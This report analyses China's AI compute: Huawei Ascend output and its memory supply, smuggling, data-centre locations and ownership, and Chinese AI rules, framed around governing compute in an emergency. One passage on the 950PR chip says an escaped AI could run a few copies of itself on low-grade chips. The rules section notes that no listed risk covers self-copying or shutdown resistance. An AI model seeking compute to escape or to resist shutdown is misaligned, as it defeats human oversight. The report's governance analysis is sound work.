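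The figure of 430,000 older 910Cs is based on how much stockpiled memory Huawei has left. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each. Chip production used 122 million gigabytes through the end of 2025, including the memory in failed packages. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would make about 280,000 working 910Cs. Smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpiled memory in 2025, which left enough for another 150,000.

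The total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and the 750,000 950PRs come from a press report of Huawei's own plans. Epoch AI admits that its estimate of smuggled memory is close to guesswork. It took the unusually high revenue of two distributors suspected of selling restricted HBM and converted it to gigabytes at $15 per gigabyte. But an error in that estimate would hardly change the total, since smuggled memory accounts for only 80,000 of the 2026 950DTs and part of the 910Cs.

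The Chinese HBM is a bigger worry. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese maker yet had HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the source. If CXMT and XMC delivered little in 2026, either the 240,000 950DTs don't all exist or their memory came from somewhere else. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that DeepSeek alone plans to put at least 160,000 950DTs into a data centre in Inner Mongolia, and that Huawei has disclosed little about how it makes its memory.

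Chip prices are consistent with a memory shortage. Huawei raised its quote for the 950DT by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Reuters reporting relayed in China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000 when it found that Nvidia's B300 gives 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 gives more than six times as much.

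Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the rated computing power, so its total is about 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, its total is only 6% of Nvidia's.

The 880,000 H100e figure may also overstate the 910C's performance. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's and counts it as about 0.8 of an H100. The newer 950 counts as only 0.5, although it is faster than the 910C at 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. If the 910C were not credited with an 8-bit mode it lacks, Huawei's total would fall to about 710,000 H100e.

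The cheap 950PR is still better for running a model than its low-grade memory suggests. It has about half of an H100's arithmetic speed, about half its memory speed and 60% more memory capacity. Eight of them could just about hold a one-terabyte model, not counting working memory. Patel and colleagues dismissed this kind of memory as unsuitable for leading language models at large scale, and they may be right for a company serving millions of customers. But an escaped AI that wanted to keep a few copies running would need less performance.

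### What happens after the stockpile

Epoch AI's estimates for 2027 and 2028 cover what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. On that basis, Huawei's output would rise from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to just under a million in 2028. Nvidia's would rise to nearly 100 million over the same period, so Huawei would still make only around 1% as much.

The most important assumption is how fast CXMT expands. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chipmakers compete for it, plus all of XMC's, which is a tenth as much. It also assumes Nvidia gets about half of the world's HBM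 in 2026 and 44% after that.

By 2028 memory explains much less of the gap in computing power between Nvidia and Huawei. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as Huawei's, which multiplies to a gap of nearly 200 times. In 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory, but its chips do nine times as much arithmetic per gigabyte, so the gap is about 100 times.

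Part of that widening comes from Huawei's design choices. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* describes a roadmap in which the 960, due in 2027, has 288 gigabytes of memory and 2 PFLOPS (million billion operations per second) of 8-bit arithmetic. The version of the 950DT in Epoch AI's model has 96 gigabytes and 1 PFLOPS, so the 960 has three times the memory but only twice the arithmetic. This makes Huawei's output look worse in H100e, but it may be sensible for running models. Counting memory speed instead of arithmetic, Epoch AI puts Huawei's output with Chinese HBM at the equivalent of 300,000 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028, or 3.2% of Nvidia's.

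The forecast for 2030 is much rougher. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its DRAM capacity by then and to use more than 30% of it for HBM, and some put China's total capacity at 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month. Epoch AI uses a deliberately optimistic figure of 2 million, with 30% going to HBM. HBM capacity would then be 18 times its level at the end of 2026. With that much HBM, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in a year. Even if Nvidia's output didn't grow after 2028, it would still be about seven times Huawei's.

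For governing the Chinese pool, it is more useful to compare China's chip output with its own stock and targets than with Nvidia. An output of 12 million H100e in one year would be more than twice China's entire stock in late 2026. It would also exceed the Chinese government's 2030 target for the whole national stock, about 10 million H100e, which suggests that planners in Beijing aren't counting on output near that level.

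Smuggling probably could not make up the difference sooner. Epoch AI tried a case where smugglers bring in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei in 2028. This would cost more than $40 billion and give Huawei about 11 million H100e, still a ninth of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI calls the case implausible, and recent prices support that judgment. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports a Shenzhen broker's claim that the price of a single unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, rose from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At 24 to 36 gigabytes a unit, that is $110 to $170 per gigabyte, around ten times what Epoch AI assumed.

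### Huawei's plan

Huawei is more optimistic. At its annual conference, Huawei Connect, in September 2026, it moved up the launch of its 960DT chip by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Its slides from April had still put the 960 in the fourth quarter of 2027 (Huawei, 2026). The 960PR is planned for the third quarter of 2027, the 970 for 2028 and the 980 for 2029. Each generation is supposed to double the performance of the one before.

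SMIC's process improvements can't deliver much of that doubling. The 950 and 960 use the same process, and the next process, probably for the 970, fits only 20% more transistors into the same area. To quadruple the 950's performance by 2028, Huawei has to put more silicon into each package, using more dies or larger ones. If it relied on area alone, each chip would take more than three times as much wafer area, assembly would have more chances to fail, and SMIC's spare capacity would shrink quickly.

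Huawei may not have solved its memory problem, even though it launched the 960DT early. According to a report in *The Information*, relayed by Stan, Huawei has told some customers that the chip will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. The report's sources include smugglers and Huawei customers. US rules bar both companies from selling this memory to China. Both say they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020. If the report is right, Huawei has finished the design early but doesn't have the parts to build the chip in quantity.

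To compensate for weak chips, Huawei connects more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend chips with fast optical links, while Nvidia's standard rack joins 72 chips. In 2025 Huawei announced systems of 8,192 chips for the Ascend 950 and 15,488 for the 960. The systems it has shown since are smaller. The 950 system on display in July 2026 had 1,024 chips (董 2026, *华为全联接大会*), and the 960 system announced in September has 4,096 (杨 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*). At its rated speed of 8 billion billion 8-bit operations per second, the 960 system would equal about 4,000 H100s.

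These systems are still large, and Huawei plans to link them into clusters of 100,000 chips or more. But the number of chips is a poor guide to how well they work together. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed, whereas in Huawei's largest systems, data between distant chips has to cross shared links that can get congested. Epoch AI thinks good software could make up for some of this, but Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how much.

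Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks two layers of logic to fit more transistors in the same area without finer printing. Huawei says its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre and uses 41% less power. The first folded Ascend comes only in 2030, and Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process in 2031. Yield is again the difficulty, because both dies in a stack must work. If 70% of phone dies work, about half of random pairs do. With 800 mm² dies, only about 1% of pairs would. Huawei can raise the yield by using smaller dies or testing dies before bonding them, and foreign companies can still sell it most of the bonding equipment. Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a much finer process.

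ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) also reports that Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, though he admitted that market figures are hard to collect. For legal sales this is very likely true. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of AI chips to China in its last quarter before it stopped shipping them in November. Huawei would take in about $3.8 billion a quarter from selling 1.5 million chips a year, even at an average of $10,000 each. But Xu's comparison leaves out smuggled Nvidia chips, which may have added between 500,000 and 1.4 million H100e in 2026, compared with Huawei's 880,000. Xu also conceded that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand even in China.

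### How 2027 could settle the disagreements

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis agree about memory, partly because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's data. It is less clear whether SMIC has as much spare capacity as SemiAnalysis thinks. A sudden increase in HBM supply, whether from looser US rules or more smuggling, would test this. If Ascend output then jumped into the millions within about half a year, SMIC must have had the dies. If output barely changed, something other than memory was limiting Huawei's output.

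Huawei's production plans already give some reason to doubt that SMIC could make dies for several million more chips. Huawei plans to make only 750,000 950PRs, even though the chip doesn't need HBM and demand for compute in China is enormous. That may be because customers don't want many chips with slow memory, or because CXMT is selling that memory to phone and computer makers instead. But SMIC's yields may also be worse than outsiders think.

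The best test of Epoch AI's forecast would be a teardown of 950DTs and 960DTs bought in 2027. If most of them contain memory from CXMT or XMC, and total output is near the forecast, that would support it. Korean memory would mean that China's HBM industry is behind schedule. Large numbers of Ascends with Chinese memory would mean that Epoch AI was too pessimistic, and there are some signs of this. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huawei will present its own HBM design in February 2027, with twice as many data connections as the current standard, but a conference paper doesn't show that anyone can manufacture the design in volume.

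Huawei will have kept to its roadmap if customers can buy the 960DT in quantity by spring and someone outside Huawei measures a full 4,096-chip system doing useful work. Training a leading model from start to finish on Ascend chips would be even stronger evidence. DeepSeek and other top Chinese labs still rely largely on Nvidia chips for training and use Chinese chips mainly to run the finished models.

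### The other Chinese chipmakers

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute. If that share holds for 2026, China's other chipmakers will together make around 220,000 H100e that year. ChinaTalk counted 204,000 H100e from them in total through the end of 2025, so their output is growing fast from a small base.

Cambricon, a Beijing company that designs only AI chips, is the strongest of the independents. ByteDance is a keen customer, and Deng (2026) reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that Cambricon and Huawei are set to dominate Chinese AI servers. But Cambricon competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and CXMT's memory. It has raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30% in two months, and the smaller MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised their prices similarly.

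Alibaba and Baidu design chips partly for their own data centres. This matters for governance because there may be no sale to record when a company uses chips it designed itself.

Hygon makes ordinary server processors as well as AI chips. Biren and Moore Threads, which design general-purpose graphics chips like Nvidia's, are smaller. Hart (2026) reports in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* that Biren's revenue grew almost twentyfold in a year, to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026. Huawei would charge about that much for 5,000 950DTs. These companies could become important if China gets plenty of HBM. Until then, each chip they build with Chinese HBM mostly means one fewer for Huawei.

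### How much owes nothing to a foreign seller

Hardly any of Huawei's 2025 output was fully Chinese, since its chips used foreign memory and many also had TSMC dies. In 2026, all 750,000 of the 950PR chips and 240,000 of the 950DTs could have both logic and memory from Chinese factories. Those chips would be two thirds of Huawei's total and provide about 500,000 H100e, or 57% of its compute. If Downing is right that Chinese HBM isn't yet available in volume, the share of compute falls to 43%.

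Smuggled Nvidia chips add to the pool, so the fully Chinese share of all new compute is lower. Huawei, its Chinese rivals, smugglers and the few H200s that got in may together have added between 1.7 and 2.6 million H100e in 2026. Between a fifth and two fifths of that would be fully Chinese, depending mainly on how much was smuggled and where Huawei's rivals got their parts. The share could fall in 2027 even while Huawei's output grows, if most 960DTs run on Korean memory.

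A stricter definition would put the share at zero, because SMIC prints chips with ASML's machines and CXMT depends on American and Japanese equipment. But those machines are already in Chinese factories and can keep working for years, as long as someone supplies parts and repairs. Foreign governments have more control over how fast the factories expand than over this year's output.

Even if foreign governments stopped all smuggling of chips and HBM, China could add about half a million H100e a year now and around a million a year by 2028, and considerably more if Huawei keeps making chips like the 950PR. Those chips would never cross a border, so foreign investigators would have no customs records or export licences to search. Huawei and its Chinese rivals would hold the sales records, and only the Chinese authorities could demand to see them.

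## Where do the chips sit, and who runs them?

China's AI chips are spread over at least several dozen data centres, and more likely several hundred. The three largest sites found so far have roughly 300,000 H100e between them, or 6% to 10% of the national stock. Technology companies run most of the large sites. State telecom operators, local governments and small rental companies run much of the rest.

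In an emergency, it makes a big difference whether investigators have ten buildings to check or five hundred, and whether anyone has a list of them.

### East Data, West Computing

In February 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and three other agencies launched the East Data, West Computing programme. Most demand for computing comes from the rich eastern cities, where land and power are expensive. The plan was to build data centres in the west, where both are plentiful, and send work to them over optical fibre. The programme has eight regional hubs. Four of them, in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, are meant to take work from elsewhere. The other four are around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, and the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing, which share one.

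Even in the eastern hubs, many data centres are outside the big cities. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* describes Shaoguan, north of Guangzhou, as a supplement to the Pearl River Delta, and Wuhu as a cluster for the Yangtze Delta. Qingyang, a remote city in Gansu, was one of the smaller clusters, but it had attracted the cloud company Kingsoft, and Huawei and all three state telecom operators had plans there.

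Planners wanted 300 EFLOPS of national computing capacity by 2025 (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*). That target uses 32-bit arithmetic and includes ordinary computing, so it isn't comparable with the ministry's 16-bit figures for AI. In 2023, a year into the programme, China had 633 large data centres and 60 "intelligent computing centres", the official name for centres that specialise in AI. Direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) by mid-2024, according to the National Data Bureau, which said the programme had led to 200 billion yuan of investment overall. The official figure for AI capacity has nearly tripled since mid-2025, but some of that growth would have happened without the programme, because companies like ByteDance need the chips.

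The next step is to connect the centres, so that a customer in Shanghai can use spare chips in Gansu. Officials call this the national integrated computing network. A plan from December 2023 called for the hubs to get more than 60% of new capacity by the end of 2025, and for data to travel between them within 20 milliseconds. In May 2025 MIIT added a plan for pooling. Data centre operators are supposed to describe their capacity in a standard format, and scheduling platforms then match jobs to it. The ministry wants most public capacity connected by 2028. Scheduling jobs requires information on what each centre has, so the network would also give the state a better view of the pool.

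Pooling chips is much harder than linking data centres with fibre. Software written for Nvidia chips must be changed to run on Ascends, and an owner with good customers has little reason to let someone else schedule the machines. Introl, a company that sells data-centre services, describes in *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* a network that went live in December 2025 and links 40 cities with 55,000 kilometres of fibre. Its operators claim 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That may be true for some jobs, but chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and a signal takes about 10 milliseconds to cross 2,000 kilometres of fibre, thousands of times longer than between neighbouring racks. The fibre link also doesn't show that anyone has pooled the chips in those cities.

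The state telecom operators do much of the building. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* lists China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom as developers of an NDRC network of AI data centres with Huawei chips at the eight hubs.

Many cities also subsidise customers through compute vouchers, which pay part of a small company's bill for renting AI chips. The *Financial Times* found at least 17 cities offering them in March 2024, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000 each. Shenzhen has budgeted up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year. The vouchers help startups and also help fill local data centres that might otherwise stand empty.

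### Why so many centres stood idle

Many of China's new AI data centres stood empty. Companies and local governments announced more than 500 AI data centre projects in 2023 and 2024 and finished at least 150, according to Introl, which also reports that up to 80% of the capacity went unused in some places. The 80% figure is the top of a range from Chinese news outlets that *MIT Technology Review* quoted in March 2025. Reuters reported in July 2025 that utilisation was 20% to 30%.

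Official figures are higher because they count racks that have equipment in them, even if the servers are idle. By that measure, about 63% of the racks in the eight hubs were occupied in mid-2024. This figure and the lower one for actual use could both be accurate.

Local officials had good reasons to build anyway. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that China assesses regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A data centre counts as investment and innovation before it has any customers. It also provides construction work, which many places needed after the property market collapsed.

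Private companies entered the market because chips were scarce and rents were high. Lotus, best known for making the seasoning MSG, agreed in 2023 to buy 330 Nvidia servers for 693 million yuan. The rent for a server with eight H100s then fell from a peak of 180,000 yuan a month to 75,000 by early 2025, according to *MIT Technology Review*. Many startups had given up training their own large models because they could download good ones for free.

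Bad engineering probably contributed more to the western centres' problems than their distance from users, which people often blame. A centre with a mixture of chips, slow connections between them and inexperienced staff is useless for a large training run and expensive to use for anything else. Distance is a weak explanation for AI because a round trip to a data centre 3,000 kilometres away adds only about 30 milliseconds, too little for a chatbot user to notice.

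The NDRC began a national review in early 2025. According to Reuters, projects started after 20 March that year had to show a power contract and meet a minimum utilisation rate, and local governments could no longer take part in small ones. Reuters counted more than 100 cancelled projects in 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. Officials hoped to sell the surplus computing capacity through the national network.

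The glut has since ended, at least for good chips. By the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) in mainland China, three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if they could use idle chips nearby. Demand for Huawei's chips also looks strong. Shenzhen's cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910Cs was already 92% booked, according to a weaker source, AI Newspaper Today's *China Powers Up First 10,000-Chip AI Supercluster*. Any capacity still idle is probably old, weak or badly run.

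### Beijing's push for Chinese chips

Chinese officials want data centres to use Chinese chips. They also want Chinese companies to have good models, and Nvidia's chips are still better for training them. Officials have tried to get both by limiting who can buy foreign chips and what buyers can use them for.

The pressure increased in July 2025, just after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again. The CAC, China's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip, which Nvidia denied. In August, Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg.

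In November 2025 Reuters reported a much stricter order, which required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Centres less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed and cancel orders for more, while officials would decide case by case about the others. The order isn't public and Reuters relied on unnamed sources, so it's hard to know how strictly officials enforce it. The order could apply widely, because Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state money in AI data centres since 2021 and found that most centres had received some. It doesn't cover a company that pays for its own data centre, though the company still needs permission to import foreign chips. Any foreign chips removed from state-funded centres probably went to someone else in China, since they were too valuable to scrap.

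Local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved most of 39 planned data centres, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. The 39 centres were to use more than 115,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, which US rules barred from China at the time. The companies planned to put about 70% of the chips in one compound in Xinjiang. The approvals don't show that the chips arrived, but they do show that companies felt safe listing restricted chips in official paperwork.

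Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips for inference where possible, according to a report in *The Information* relayed by AsiaOne. US limits were looser. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that the US was licensing a wider group of buyers at the time, and according to James, it allowed ByteDance and Tencent up to 100,000 each. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

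Nvidia then stopped shipping. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Reuters' sources say 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the latest quarter can't cover them all, because that would be only $4,000 a chip. At anything like a normal price, the money would buy fewer than 100,000. Either Nvidia hasn't counted most of the stockpile as sold to China, or the stockpile is smaller than the sources think.

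A weaker Nvidia product may eventually matter more. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with US export rules and have a combined list price above $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. If each card had only a tenth of an H100's computing power, they would add 300,000 H100e. But the orders may not be filled. In September 2025 the CAC told companies to stop buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D, according to the *Financial Times*.

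### Measuring Horinger from space

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's campus at Horinger, near the Inner Mongolian capital Hohhot, has 81,000 H100 equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers, and cost $6.4 billion. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, explain how they used satellite images to make these estimates without going inside.

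Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to remove. The cooling towers and chillers are usually on the roof or next to the building, where they are visible in satellite images. Their type, size and number show how much heat the building can remove, and so how much power its computers can use. The whole site typically draws about 1.3 times as much power as the computers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Horinger therefore needs roughly 220 megawatts from the grid.

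The campus has three zones with almost identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye left out the North zone because its buildings have few cooling towers, and AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power as ordinary servers in the same space. The other two zones had four apparently complete buildings, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the buildings were running. They saw water vapour above some of the cooling towers and coloured "ghosts" around some of the fans. The ghosts appear because a satellite can record different colours at slightly different moments, and a spinning blade moves in between. By August 2026 three of the four buildings were running, and Epoch AI expects the fourth to start in December.

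The 286 megawatts estimated from the cooling equipment is a maximum, and some racks may be empty. Epoch AI therefore multiplies it by the reported occupancy rate for the area's racks, about 76%, which gives 216 megawatts for all four buildings, or 170 for the three in operation.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. At 0.76 H100e each, the 910Cs account for nearly all of the 81,000 H100e.

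The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, a fourfold range. As a check, Cottier and Bye note that their estimate would use only 11% of the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March. The estimate is therefore possible, but by the same check, so is one half or twice as large.

The cost estimate is even weaker. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger, the VNET site discussed below and an American site all come to about $38 million per megawatt, so it evidently multiplies each site's power capacity by a standard price. Huawei could have paid much less, because it makes its own chips and builds in China.

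The American site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data centre. It has 1.1 million H100e and 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so Horinger has about 7% as much compute. Horinger uses two and a half times as much power per H100e. The gap in compute is growing. Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.8 million H100e in early 2027, while Horinger would have about 104,000 by then and 141,000 a year later.

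### DeepSeek's planned cluster

DeepSeek is reportedly planning a cluster of at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, but it doesn't exist yet. The reports all go back to Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek would use the chips to run its models for customers and has no current plans to train on them.

The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* also relies on Bloomberg, but it doesn't give the number or model of the chips, and it notes that DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan. It places the site in Ulanqab, with about one gigawatt of power and a partial opening in late 2027 or early 2028. Several outlets have repeated the same anonymous report, which doesn't make the number of chips more certain.

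If the report is right, the chips would equal about 80,000 H100s, because Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950 at half an H100. Horinger has almost exactly that much compute now. At Horinger's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, they would use about 240 megawatts, a quarter of the planned site's power.

Huawei may struggle to deliver the 160,000 chips DeepSeek ordered. Memory shortages could limit its 950DT output to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, and the order could take more than a year to fill, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push*. This fits Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will make 320,000 950DTs in 2026. DeepSeek would need half of them.

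### Who holds the chips

The company that owns a data centre's building may not own the chips inside, and the chips' owner may rent them to others. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, but its cloud customers probably do much of the computing. At a larger site in Ulanqab, the data-centre company VNET runs the campus and ByteDance may own and use the chips, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. VNET could cut the power without knowing what the chips were doing.

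**Technology companies** are the largest group. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024. Alibaba has AI data centres in at least four cities. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines Meituan's claim.

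These companies hold roughly 800,000 H100e, or two fifths of the end-of-2025 stock of 2.1 million. This estimate assumes that they have four fifths of the legally imported chips, half of the Ascends, and most of the chips that Alibaba and Baidu design for themselves. It leaves out any smuggled chips, and the real share could easily be half. These companies also use a lot of compute abroad, and Graylin and colleagues report that they do most of their frontier training there.

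**State telecom operators** had roughly 100 EFLOPS of their own AI capacity in mid-2025, according to their half-year reports. That was about an eighth of the official national total at the time, and a smaller share of outside estimates. The operators' share may be growing, since they are central to the national network and have little choice but to use Chinese chips.

**Local governments** are harder to count because they often own a centre through a city investment company and pay someone else to run it. The Shenzhen cluster gives an idea of the size of these centres. Its 10,000 chips should equal about 7,600 H100e, but its advertised capacity of 11,000 petaflops would equal about 11,000. Either the cluster has more chips than its name suggests or the advertised capacity is overstated.

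**Small companies and grey-market renters** probably have many of the smuggled chips. Large companies may use some of them by renting from a smaller company that doesn't say where it got them. A large company can therefore use smuggled chips that don't appear in its accounts.

State and private ownership are also becoming harder to tell apart. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and that central and local governments are seeking shares in startups.

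### A few large sites and many small ones

VNET's Ulanqab campus is the largest Chinese site with a published estimate. The table compares it with the other sites described above.

| Site | Chips | H100e in late 2026 | Planned or projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | Ascend 910C | 123,000 | 388,000 in late 2027 |
| Huawei, Horinger | Ascend 910C and 910B | 81,000 | 141,000 in early 2028 |
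| DeepSeek, Ulanqab | Ascend 950DT | None | About 80,000, opening from late 2027 |
| Xinjiang compound | Nvidia H100 and H200 | Unknown | About 80,000 |
| Shenzhen | Ascend 910C | About 7,600 | Unknown |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,112,000 | 1,824,000 in early 2027 |

Cottier and Bye searched China's major data centre hubs and found only two sites, VNET's campus and Huawei's campus at Wuhu, that are likely to match or exceed Horinger. If Wuhu has 80,000 to 120,000 H100e, the three sites together have about 300,000.

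The remaining 2.7 to 4.7 million H100e must be in smaller sites, unless the search missed a big one. Even if every other site were as large as Horinger, it would take 33 to 58 of them to hold the remainder. Most are surely much smaller. In the plan for Xinjiang and Qinghai, the 38 centres outside the main compound would have had about 900 chips each.

The three largest sites also give a rough idea of how concentrated the whole stock is. Their sizes are consistent with a pattern in which the site ranked *r* has 123,000/√*r* H100e, so the fourth would have about 61,000 and the hundredth about 12,000. If that pattern holds, the 20 largest sites would have about 900,000 H100e, between a fifth and a third of the stock, and the whole stock would be spread across 170 to 440 sites. Three sites are very few to base a pattern on, but the result is plausible because China had finished at least 150 AI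 data centres by the end of 2024.

China's chips aren't much more scattered than America's. Colossus 2 has about 3% of American AI compute, and the Ulanqab campus has 2% to 4% of China's. The bigger difference may be in ownership. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so contacting those five companies would reach the owners of most of it. Contacting a similar number of owners in China might cover half of the country's compute.

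Huawei's best chips are the easiest to locate. If Epoch AI is right about what the Ulanqab and Horinger sites contain, together they hold about 270,000 Ascend 910Cs, more than a quarter of those sold by the middle of 2026. Smuggled Nvidia chips are probably spread much more thinly. A few dozen fit in an ordinary server room, which has no cooling towers that would show up in satellite images.

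## What do China's AI rules require?

China's binding AI rules apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China, and most of these rules concern what the services show users. A company that trains a model and keeps it in-house doesn't have to register it, and no AI safety rule requires data centre owners to report their chips. Chinese regulators have described the danger of AI escaping human control in more detail each year since 2024, but in guidance that companies can ignore without breaking the law.

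China has no general AI law. The government prefers to add AI provisions to existing laws, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety. Scholars have drafted complete AI laws, including a model law by a group under Zhou Hui at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. But Cheung and Wang (2026) note in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that this was independent research that neither the legislature nor the cabinet had requested.

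Ng's *AI Policy in China* sorts the existing rules into layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The table roughly follows that order and adds the export controls the government proposed in October 2026.

| Rule | Date | What triggers it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration | March 2022 | An online service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people | Yes |
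| Generative AI registration | August 2023 | Such a service, if it offers generative AI to the public in mainland China | Yes |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Nothing a company does | No new duties |
| AI ethics review | 2026 | Research that raises ethical risks | Yes, but institutions mostly review themselves |
| Opinions on AI agents | May 2026 | Developing or using agents | Policy guidance |
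| TC260 frameworks and standards | From 2024 | A company's choice, or a regulator's use of them | Voluntary on paper |
| AI export controls | October 2026 (draft) | Sending listed technology abroad | Some registration now, the rest once final |

### Registering a public service

The CAC, China's internet regulator, has run an algorithm registry since March 2022. A company must register the algorithm behind an online service within ten working days of launch if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities". That covers most large services that recommend videos, rank news or let people post. In January 2023 the CAC extended the duty to software that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. To register, a company must explain what type of algorithm it uses and submit its own risk assessment.

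Generative AI services need a second, harder registration under interim measures that took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover anyone offering generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must complete a security assessment and register, and in practice it must do both before launch. A company building on someone else's registered model needs only a lighter local registration. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

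The assessment reflects the regulator's priorities. Companies follow the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), in which TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine are kinds of discrimination. Twelve are commercial offences and violations of people's rights, and two are inaccurate and unreliable answers. None of the 31 is a model that copies itself, resists shutdown or takes over computers.

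These requirements became a national standard in November 2025. Such standards are officially voluntary, but a company that can't meet this one has little chance of registering its service.

### The Cybersecurity Law and ethics review

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an AI clause that commits the state to support AI research, promote computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring. Concordia AI regards the clause as a policy signal that creates no new binding duties for AI developers.

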